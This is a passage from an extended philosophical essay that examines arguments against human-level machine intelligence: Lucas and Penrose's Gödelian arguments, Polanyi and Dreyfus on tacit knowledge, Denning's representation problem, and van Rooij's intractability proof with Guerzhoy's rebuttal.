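2. A machine that models a human mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence *G* that this machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.
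5. So the person can do something the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
6. This applies to every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

You could repair the machine by giving it *G* as a new axiom, but it would then be a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. You could also program it to keep adding such sentences forever. Lucas answers that it would have to generate them by some finite rule, and the system that includes this rule has a Gödel sentence too. He compares the debate to a game in which his opponent must name one machine and stick to it, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

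Lucas accepted that machines might one day reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and do better than people in nearly all respects. He even called the question on which they fail "rather niggling". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But reaching human level requires only nearly all of those abilities, so a machine could do so and still fail on its own Gödel sentence.

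Lucas also allowed that people might create a mind by building something extremely complicated, though he would refuse to call it a machine. This exception can't cover an ordinary computer, which follows definite rules even when it runs a trained network that surprises its makers.

### Whether a person can see that the sentence is true

The argument's weak point is the claim that a person can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that conditional too. If *F* is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including *G*, which makes *G* false. So a person can outdo the machine only if she knows that *F* is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail.

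It can be very hard to tell whether a system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the leading logicians of the century, suggested to Gödel that the theorem might not apply to a system Church had devised. Two other logicians later proved it inconsistent. The same difficulty arises if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is added to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. Arithmetic can prove this by checking the smaller primes, so the new system is inconsistent. Anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore have settled the conjecture when Goldbach proposed it in 1742.

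Lucas anticipated the objection and argued that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, which people withdraw once they notice them. He pointed out that a truly inconsistent system could prove any statement, whereas people refuse to assert some statements. He added that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of a system's consistency inside that system, and that a person can give informal reasons for its consistency from outside it. In any case, he thought, we have to assume that we are consistent in order to think at all.

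These are decent reasons to believe that people are more or less consistent, but a machine could have similar reasons. It could keep one list of statements it has proved and another of statements it has good grounds to believe, and the second list could include the statement that the first is consistent. Lucas could apply Gödel's method to both lists together, but he would then face the same problem as before, because he would need to know that the combined list was consistent.

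Lucas also needs to know that *F* is consistent. He could infer this from his own consistency if he knew that *F* matched his mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that if we are formal systems, we certainly can't find out which one by introspection. Brain scientists might tell us, but that information would come from outside *F*, and there is no contradiction in *F* proving *G* with outside help. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf similarly concluded in 1967 that, for all we know, each of us is a Turing machine but can't find out which.

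Turing had already discussed this "mathematical objection" in 1950, using a result of his own. Any computer that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some of them wrongly or not at all, such as whether a certain other machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine is not outwitting all of them at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, and that he could outwit any machine that anyone named. His reply deals with Turing's last remark but doesn't prove that the human intellect is free of such limits.

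A similar limit is easy to construct for a person. One critic, Daryl McCullough, proposed the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose". Penrose is a physicist who has defended arguments like Lucas's since 1989. If he held this belief unassailably, it would be false. So if all his unassailable beliefs are true, this isn't one of them, and the sentence is true. Other people can believe it without contradiction, but that doesn't show they are cleverer than Penrose. Penrose (1996) called such sentences a travesty of his argument, because he was discussing the methods of proof that mathematicians share, not the beliefs of one person. But if those shared methods form a system, mathematicians as a group may be just as unable to establish its consistency.

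McCarthy answered a related argument, that people can solve problems no computer can. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can solve every problem in certain areas, such as deciding whether an equation in several variables has a solution in whole numbers. Yet people solve such problems all the time. For example, *x*² + *x* = 2*y* + 1 has no solution, because the left side is always even and the right side is always odd. McCarthy pointed out that people can't guarantee to solve every problem of this kind either, so to match people, a program only has to solve the ones they can solve.

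### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a lecture in 1951. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains it in terms of three sets. *T* contains the true statements of mathematics. *K* contains those that an idealised human mind could prove, without the limitations and defects of actual minds. *F* contains those that some formal system can prove. Suppose that *K* contains only truths. If *K* were the same as *F*, the Gödel sentence of *F* would be true, but the idealised mind could not prove it. So

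$$K\neq F\ \text{ for every formal system } F,\quad\text{or}\quad K\neq T$$

Either no machine can match an idealised human mind at mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that no human can prove. Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact".

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, because he thought it would be irrational for human reason to ask questions it could never answer. But he knew that his theorems didn't prove this, and he hoped that someone would eventually do so by resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

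Koellner describes a formal theory of truth and provability, called EAT, that seems to include every assumption Lucas's side relies on. Logicians can prove Gödel's either-or conclusion in EAT, but they have also shown that it is impossible to prove there that the mind surpasses every machine. This is a more serious problem for Lucas than a gap in one argument, because no other argument from the same assumptions will work either.

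The debate is also less relevant to engineering because it concerns an idealised mind. Real mathematicians get tired, make mistakes and die, so a machine could match every mathematician who ever lives without matching the idealised one.

### Penrose's arguments

Penrose objects that mathematicians can at least recognise this ideal. Their errors are correctable, and given enough time they can usually tell whether a proof is right. He asks how they could do this if they are only computers and the ideal is beyond computation. But a program can also keep approaching something it can never complete. For example, it can go on proving new truths of arithmetic for ever, although no program can list them all.

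His basic conclusion, more cautious than Lucas's, is that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound (to prove only truths). Chalmers agrees, but notes that they might be following a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

Penrose finds this very implausible. Such an algorithm would have to handle problems beyond standard set theory, and doing so would not have helped our remote ancestors. He therefore thinks natural selection must have favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But selection for a general ability can produce skills that nobody needed at the time, such as reading, whether or not the ability is computational.

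Penrose also argues that people would recognise the algorithm's axioms and rules as valid, since they wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, which has no neat list of rules. Logicians can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but one of those rules could be almost as complicated as the brain. Penrose answers that even if a trained robot is too complicated to understand, people could know the procedures that produced it. People do know the procedures used to train today's neural networks, but that doesn't show that the methods the networks learn are right.

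*Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose's book of 1994, contains a more original argument, which doesn't require anyone to examine the algorithm:

1. Suppose that a system *F* captures every method of mathematical proof available to you.
2. Your methods are sound, so *F* is sound. Add to *F* the statement that it captures your methods. The larger system, *F*′, must be sound too, because you have only added a truth.
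3. So the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true, and *F*′ cannot prove it.
4. But you have just inferred that sentence from the assumption that *F* captures your methods. Since *F*′ contains your methods and this assumption, it should be able to infer the sentence too.
5. This is a contradiction, so *F* does not capture your methods, and neither does any other formal system.

Chalmers took this argument more seriously than the earlier ones, but he found that certainty about your own consistency leads to a contradiction even if you are not a machine. Let *B*(*H*) mean that you believe *H*, and construct a sentence such that

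$$H\leftrightarrow\neg B(H)$$

If you believed *H*, you would realise that you believed it and conclude that it was false, so you would be inconsistent. You are certain that you are consistent, so you conclude that you don't believe *H*. But that makes *H* true, so now you believe it and have contradicted yourself. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but can't be unassailably certain of it, so Penrose blamed the wrong assumption.

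Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if it covers only simple statements of the form "this computation never halts". Chalmers's sentence *H* is not of this form, so the restriction excludes it. Mathematicians avoid similar paradoxes by reasoning about sets, and sets of sets, but not about the set of all sets. The restriction is a good reply to Chalmers, but Penrose's argument also needs reasoning about which system captures your methods, and a claim about that is not a statement about whether a computation halts.

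Logicians have therefore tried to write out the argument precisely. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that it needs ideas of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability, and such ideas tend to produce paradoxes. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose's general strategy does work in at least one reasonable theory, but the resulting argument depends on a pathological feature and is intuitively implausible.

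### Non-computable physics in the brain

If mathematicians can do something that no computer can, and their brains are physical, then some physical process in the brain must be non-computable. This would refute the principle that a computer can simulate any physical system. Penrose accepts this and expects a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity to describe such a process.

In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a combination of several states, but a measurement finds only one of them. According to Penrose, such a combination is unstable when the states involve different arrangements of mass, and it then collapses to one state without any measurement. He and Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. The proteins in these tubes would enter a combination of different shapes, extending over thousands of neurons. The collapse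 to one set of shapes could then change the strength of many connections between neurons at once.

The selection would have to be non-computable. Random selection, as in the standard theory, would not help, since Lucas's argument already covers machines that make some choices at random. When Penrose wrote in 1996, nobody had found the theory he wanted, and he called his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "far from conclusive". He also agreed with a critic that it was a fundamental problem to explain how fragile quantum states could survive in microtubules and spread between neurons.

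His argument also requires more than most non-computable physics would provide. A hypothetical computer could be connected to a device that always correctly reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do. Yet Penrose accepts that Gödel's method works against this machine too, and against a long series of even more powerful ones. So his reasoning rules out far more than computers, and he admits that it leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic". It seems more likely that the argument requires too much self-knowledge than that the brain surpasses all these imaginary machines.

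### What the theorem limits

Gödel's theorem limits machines. No consistent machine can prove every truth of arithmetic, and none can prove the consistency of the whole system it uses from within that system. But people have similar difficulties. Standard set theory is more than enough for ordinary mathematics, yet it leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians cannot now prove these in a way they would all regard as unproblematic. They can adopt new axioms, at the risk that some are false, but a machine could do the same. McCullough, quoted in Sarma's *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), says that nobody can formalise their own reasoning and be absolutely certain that the result is consistent. He regards this as a limit on reasoning about one's own reasoning, which doesn't make computers inferior to humans.

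In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This doesn't refute Lucas, who had already accepted that machines might outdo people at nearly everything. A consistent machine still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, however many other theorems it proves.

The results are more awkward for Penrose, who thinks mathematical understanding in general is non-computable. He could reply that people would still surpass these machines in principle, but in 1996 he also made practical claims. He thought that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer's lack of genuine understanding, and he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation about mathematics. Ordinary computers can now hold such conversations and discover difficult proofs, so neither ability seems to require non-computable physics.

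## The argument from knowledge that cannot be put into words

Lucas and Penrose looked for the limits of machines in mathematics, where people state what they know as exactly as they can. Another argument starts from knowledge that people can hardly state at all. You may recognise a friend on the phone from a single word, but you couldn't describe her voice well enough for a stranger to do the same. The argument runs:

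1. Human intelligence depends on practical skills, on having a body, and on a background of common sense that people share.
2. People cannot fully put this knowledge into words or rules.
3. A machine can have only the knowledge that someone has put into words or rules for it.
4. Therefore no machine can have human-level intelligence.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the best-known case that people can't put much of what they know into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus added that people need such knowledge even to tell what is relevant, and that a computer following rules can't have it. The computer scientist Peter Denning has extended the argument to machines that learn.

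### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Polanyi called this knowledge tacit. His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*). *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith, 2024) gives an example from English. Your throat vibrates at the start of "this" but not at the start of "thing". English speakers get this right effortlessly, but few have noticed that they do it.

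Polanyi thought that skilled people attend to their work through their tools, as a blind man attends to the pavement through his stick. A carpenter who starts thinking about the hammer will probably hit the nail less well. Theories and technical terms work the same way. When an expert explains an X-ray to student radiologists, the students need the expert's words to see what is in the picture, but they can't fully understand the words until they begin to see it. Polanyi concluded that a pupil has to learn such things by practising alongside a master.

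He found tacit knowledge in science too. A researcher may notice that two sets of data are slightly inconsistent, or sense whose results to trust, long before she can give a reason. If science depends on judgements like these, a machine that had only the contents of textbooks would make a poor scientist.

### Dreyfus on relevance

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) applied this idea to the programs of the time. He discussed a chess player who said, while thinking aloud, that he noticed his opponent's rook was undefended. The player can't have found this by checking every piece and every possible defender, because people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without the player considering them one by one. He called this fringe consciousness, and compared it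 to the way we notice a clock's ticking only when it stops. Once the player has zeroed in on something promising, he starts "counting out", which means working through the possible moves. Dreyfus argued that chess programs could only count out.

Language raises the same difficulty. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a nuclear test site. Dreyfus also quotes an example from Bar-Hillel, the early critic of McCarthy's Advice Taker. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and that it was hopeless to try to give a machine an encyclopedia of everything people know.

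Even with such an encyclopedia, the machine would still have to pick out the relevant facts, a problem Bar-Hillel had raised with McCarthy. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. But it could also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checks every fact that could matter will never finish. If its programmers exclude most facts in advance, it will sometimes miss the decisive one. They could write further rules for choosing which facts to check, but the machine would then need to know when those rules apply.

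Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his book from 1972, lists four assumptions that he thought lay behind researchers' optimism. His two works give these reasons to doubt them:

| Assumption | What it means | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain processes information in separate steps, using something like on/off switches | Neurons also add up signals in graded ways |
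| Psychological | The mind works on bits of information by following formal rules | Equations describe the planets' orbits, but planets don't solve equations |
| Epistemological | People can formalise all knowledge | People use language precisely without following strict rules |
| Ontological | Everything that matters for intelligence consists of independent facts | Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position |

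Supporters of rule-based programs could answer that experts follow rules unconsciously. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart replied that rules are mostly for beginners. A new chess player learns what each piece is worth, but a grandmaster simply sees what to do. They argued that the grandmaster has stopped using the beginner's rules, even unconsciously, just as a cyclist stops using training wheels.

This is a strong criticism of programs that consist of experts' rules. It is much weaker against computers in general, because a computer running a neural network follows exact rules of arithmetic without needing rules about chess or horses. In 1965 Dreyfus thought that everyday intelligence would need a computer that wasn't digital. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepts that digital computers can run neural networks and that nobody has proved AI impossible.

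### Denning on machines that learn

Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, thinks that learning doesn't solve the problem. The mistake in his title is Turing's belief that intelligence can exist without a body, and so in software. According to his publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning identifies five kinds of tacit knowledge that machine learning can't capture:

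- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning calls his central claim the representation problem. A computer can use data and instructions only if they are in a physical form that it can process, and tacit knowledge is hard to put into any such form. For example, a great violinist can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. He takes the failure of Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, as evidence that experts can't state much of what makes them experts.

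Denning also applies this argument to language models. In his view, words only stand for meanings, and the meanings come from tacit knowledge that the models don't have. To tell whether a remark is sarcastic, for example, you need to know the context. That context depends on assumptions from earlier conversations, which depended on still earlier ones, and so on without end. He concludes that larger networks trained on more words will still not acquire human culture.

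### Learning what nobody can state

You can read nearly any handwritten digit at a glance, but you can't write down rules that would let a program do the same. Suppose you tell the program that a 7 has a horizontal stroke at the top and a slanting stroke below it. This rule doesn't account for the bar that some people put through their 7s, and it also fits a 1 written with a long enough hook.

Let *f* be the function that takes an image of a digit and gives the digit a person would see in it. Stating your knowledge would require writing out *f*, but you can teach a network just by looking at some images *x*ᵢ and saying what each one is. This gives the values *f*(*x*ᵢ), and training adjusts the network to match them.

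The network must also do well on new images. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 squares, so the network can't succeed by memorising them all. Banks have used networks of this kind to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s. Phones now recognise their owners' faces, a task Dreyfus had considered an especially hard kind of pattern recognition. Engineers built both systems without having to explain how people read handwriting or recognise faces.

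Dreyfus himself describes an early case, NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. People gave it several pages of text and the correct sound for the middle letter of every string of seven characters, but no rule for choosing the sound. At first its output was noise, but after many hours of training a native speaker could easily understand it. When researchers trained the network again from different starting weights, they couldn't find any consistent set of features that it used. Dreyfus concluded that coping with a task doesn't seem to require a theory of it.

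So the third premise is false if it means that someone must state the knowledge first. Kurt Fenstermacher similarly argued in 2005, in an abstract that Meta-Guide reproduces, that our inability to state what we know doesn't imply that nobody can represent it formally. A phone recording is a small example, since it can store your friend's voice exactly even though you can't describe it.

AlphaGo divides its work roughly as Dreyfus thought chess players do: a network picks out promising moves, and a search works through what could follow. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, compare the patterns in the later AlphaZero's network with fringe consciousness, because the network responds to the whole board without searching through a list. The program has the ability that Dreyfus used awareness to explain, whether or not it has anything like awareness itself.

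Denning's representation problem has to be restated, because a violinist's skill is presumably in her brain and body and so must already have some physical form, even if nobody can read it. Denning accepts that it is "largely a mystery" how people hold tacit knowledge, but that doesn't prove a machine can't hold it too. *Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of thinking uncomputable, and Denning's argument is neither.

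### Whether a machine's know-how would be like ours

Denning responds to the success of neural networks by saying that they develop a tacit knowledge of their own, which people can't understand: "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs." He thus accepts that computers can hold tacit knowledge and claims only that theirs must differ from ours.

Dreyfus told a story, possibly a legend, that shows why this could matter. The US army trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. It did very well until researchers tried it on new photographs. The original photographs with tanks had all come from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect sunshine. Tanks and sunshine each separated the original photographs perfectly, and tanks were the right pattern to learn only because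 people were interested in them.

More varied photographs would fix this particular mistake, but Dreyfus argued that any set of examples fits many patterns, and that people choose among them with the help of their bodies, needs and upbringing. People see an object and its mirror image as similar, for example, but a network might group things by whether they have any red on them. He argued that if designers build in human preferences, they supply the intelligence themselves, and the network will fail in situations they didn't foresee.

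Language models make this argument less convincing than it was in 1992. Their training data contain a large record of what people find similar, relevant, rude or funny. Nobody had to list these judgements, and a current chatbot correctly interprets the example of the toy box in the pen. Even Smith, who thinks AGI is impossible, counts producing and interpreting language among the few human abilities that machines have already matched.

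Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know* reports on a study by researchers in Cardiff and London, who argue that people learn through upbringing and education to judge sources and admit ignorance, while language models tend to answer whether or not they have good grounds. That is a serious fault in an adviser, but researchers can measure how often it happens and train models to do it less, so it doesn't look insurmountable.

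A stronger claim would be that some know-how leaves no trace in any data. Denning says we have no idea what to measure in our bodies to reveal tacit knowledge, and Smith argues that nobody can collect representative data about things like conversations. But if a skill had no effect on anything observable, it couldn't help anyone do anything. The violinist's skill affects every note she plays. Her pupils can't look inside her brain either, but they learn by watching, listening, trying and being corrected.

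Much know-how leaves traces that nobody records, such as the pressure of a violinist's fingers on the strings. Pupils can partly make up for the missing record because they also have fingers. Denning adds that a robot could never grasp how the musician feels. He may be right, but this counts against the possibility of human-level machine intelligence only if the robot would play worse as a result.

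### Bodies and robots

*Mind Over Machine* (1986), by the Dreyfus brothers, argues that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing roughly like ours. It doesn't claim that such a machine is impossible. Engineers could in principle build a robot and let it grow up among people.

It is also unclear how much of a body intelligence needs. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites the theory that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when we say we grasp an idea. But he warns that because humans are our only example of general intelligence, we have to separate what any such intelligence needs from what ours happens to have. Someone paralysed from birth can become an excellent lawyer, so intelligence doesn't require skilful movement. Dreyfus could reply that such a person still feels hunger and pain and has grown up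 among people. A language model has none of this, so its abilities are good evidence of how far a machine can get without it.

Physical work is a better place to look for the limits of learning from text. But engineers can also teach a robot by demonstration. A person guides its arms through folding a shirt, for example, while a computer records the camera images and movements, and a neural network then learns from the recordings. Robots have learned to fold laundry this way, so at least some physical skill can pass from a person to a machine without being put into words.

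But robots have a long way to go. Smith wrote in 2024 that they lagged seriously behind language models. He lists some tasks that the psychologist Gary Marcus offered to bet a million dollars AI would not manage by the end of 2025:

- drive reliably in an unfamiliar place, even with hand-lettered signs
- drive off-road without maps, across streams and around fallen trees
- learn to ride a mountain bike on forest trails
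- babysit children in an unfamiliar home and keep them safe
- look after an elderly or infirm person's physical and psychological needs

Marcus offered the bet to Elon Musk, who didn't take it. Driverless taxis show how hard even the first task is. Waymo's cars already carry passengers in several cities, but the company maps each area in detail before starting service there. Babysitting is even harder. A good babysitter notices when the children are suspiciously quiet, and nobody could list all the other things that should worry her.

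Polanyi and Dreyfus would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, since machines do worst where people rely most on their bodies. But we would also expect it if robots simply lacked data. People have written trillions of words but have hardly ever recorded the forces in their hands as they lift a toddler out of the bath. If lack of data is the problem, robots should improve with more demonstrations and practice. If they stopped improving despite plenty of both, Dreyfus's view that they need a life like ours would become more plausible.

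Dreyfus ended his 1992 introduction with a dilemma. Researchers must either write down everything that people understand simply by being human, or build a learning machine enough like us to generalise as we do. He thought both were very unlikely to succeed. His argument against writing it all down is persuasive, and it explains Cyc's failure better than a shortage of facts does. His reasons for doubting that a machine could learn it were much weaker, because they depended largely on what networks couldn't yet do. People have always passed on skills that they couldn't explain, and machines can now learn some of them too. The argument from tacit knowledge therefore counts heavily against the idea that people must formalise intelligence before they can build it.

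## Arguments that the task is intractable or cannot be modelled

Machines can learn skills that nobody can describe, but only with enough examples and enough computation. There are two recent arguments that this will never work for human intelligence as a whole. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues say they prove that learning to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of computation. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing in ways that no mathematical model can capture, so past examples can't prepare a machine for it.

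### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to produce it by machine learning under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has perfect records of what people do in all sorts of situations, can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows that a suitable program exists. If the task is hopeless even then, they reason, it must be hopeless for real engineers, who train systems on messy text from the internet.

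They turn this into a mathematical problem, which they call AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour is another string. In each situation *s*, only some of the possible behaviours are things a person might do. If a stranger asks you the time, for example, you might tell her or say that you don't have a watch, but you wouldn't recite the alphabet backwards. Dr. Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution 𝒟, which determines how often each pair comes up. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

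$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

Here *B* is the set of all behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. The left side is how often the program does something human-like. The fraction is how often it would do so by choosing at random, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which it must beat chance. This margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

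The program only has to do slightly better than picking behaviours at random. If a quarter of all behaviours are human-like, *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², it has to behave like a person just 25.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, as *n* grows, shrinks no faster than the margin is allowed to.

A method is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning.

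### The proof

The proof shows by reduction that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, you can draw examples, each of which is a string of *n* binary digits with a label, 0 or 1. You also have a promise that one of these two statements is true:

1. Some efficient program of length *k* or less always gives the right label.
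2. No program of length *k* or less, however slow, is right more often than

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, the second term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the program might as well toss a coin. You have to find out which statement is true.

This is hard, even though being always right is very different from guessing, because you don't know which program to try. If *k* is 1,000 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs. The labels might come from a cipher, for example, and look like coin tosses to anyone without the key needed to predict them all.

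The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set the limit *K* to *k*.
3. Run Dr. Ingenia's method on some examples to get a program.
4. Test the program on new examples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
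6. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats the coin. Even if that chance is only 1 in 100, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the permitted length can beat the coin, no number of runs will find one. The procedure is therefore quick and nearly always gives the right answer. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, so Dr. Ingenia can't have had a tractable method.

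Hirahara's result depends on an unproved assumption. He showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This makes it intractable only if NP contains problems that a computer can't solve quickly (P ≠ NP). Strictly, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption that also covers programs that make random choices. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still publicly unsettled in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI had made discoveries too dangerous to publish.

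A recent result fits the majority view. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about formulas made of additions and multiplications. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that since the late 1970s researchers have considered it a "warmup" to proving P ≠ NP. So it is reasonable to grant the assumption, and with it the theorem, but it is doubtful that the theorem has anything to do with human beings.

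### Guerzhoy's criticism

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the distribution 𝒟 as a description of what people do, but in their reduction 𝒟 is whatever distribution comes with Perfect-vs-Chance, which could include labels from a secret cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on these other distributions. The proof shows only that no tractable method can learn every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples.

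Guerzhoy shows this by applying the same proof to tasks that are obviously learnable. Suppose the situations are photographs, and the behaviour is to say whether a photograph's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Since the proof uses no facts about people, every step would still apply. It would follow that no tractable method can learn to sort photographs by brightness, yet a program can easily learn to do so by averaging the brightness and finding the right cut-off. Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose contents neural networks had learned to recognise by 2012.

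Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely type random strings of letters. Problems that are intractable in general often become easy when they have enough structure. In the satisfiability problem, you have a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and have to find out whether all of them can hold at once. If P ≠ NP, no fast method works for every list. But a fast method always works when no condition mentions more than two letters, so you have to examine a particular list to show that it is hard.

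Van Rooij has answered that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can draw samples efficiently. This condition doesn't help much, because a computer can efficiently produce endless nonsense that no person would type. Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the job easier in most ways, but having to cope with every such distribution makes it far harder, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum estimate of the real difficulty.

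If the theorem applied to human behaviour, we would see its effects. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this, and say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. But if you ask a chatbot to decline a dinner invitation politely, its reply will nearly always be something a person might have written, whereas random letters would almost never make a sentence. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that such systems differ from people in more rigorous tests. That is true, but the theorem's standard was only to do slightly better than chance. They could also say that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows, so a machine might succeed in simple situations. However, chatbots also give sensible replies to documents thousands of words long.

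Van Rooij and Guest still say that AI systems are "decoys", which look like minds but aren't, and that they cannot scale. They argue that engineers make every AI system within hours, months or years, which isn't nearly long enough to solve an intractable problem. They assume that learning human behaviour is intractable, which Guerzhoy disputes. In a news item from Radboud University, the researchers compare AI models to tide tables, which people used long before anyone understood the tides. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. But tide tables do predict the tides, and a machine could likewise match people's abilities without explaining them.

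### What a better proof would need

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that the distribution of that behaviour is hard to learn. Nobody has such a description. Guerzhoy considers the shortcut of finding some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and no tractable method can learn to predict the output of a good cipher without the key. But the task may become easy if the records include the key and the person's working. Without the key, people couldn't predict the output either, so a machine's failure would not show that it was less intelligent than they are.

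A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. But for any particular problem that a computer can solve, some method does well. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so the proof would have to show that no bias is suitable for learning human behaviour.

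Children are evidence that a suitable bias exists, because they learn to behave like other people in less than twenty years from a limited number of examples. One could reply that evolution gave them this bias and needed billions of years to find it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that evolution is also a physical process, so if no physical process could tractably produce creatures that use language, either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

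The selection effect that weakens other arguments from evolution applies here too, because intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet even if that took extraordinary luck. The intelligence of octopuses and crows, which evolved separately from ours, counts against such luck, at least once simple brains existed. However long evolution took to find a good way of learning, people can now study the result.

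Even a sound proof of this kind would have limited scope, because AI-by-Learning requires a machine to act like a person. A machine could be as capable as people and still fail Dr. Ingenia's test because it behaved differently. For example, a pocket calculator does not multiply ten-digit numbers as a person does, since most people would get the answer wrong or give up. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games.

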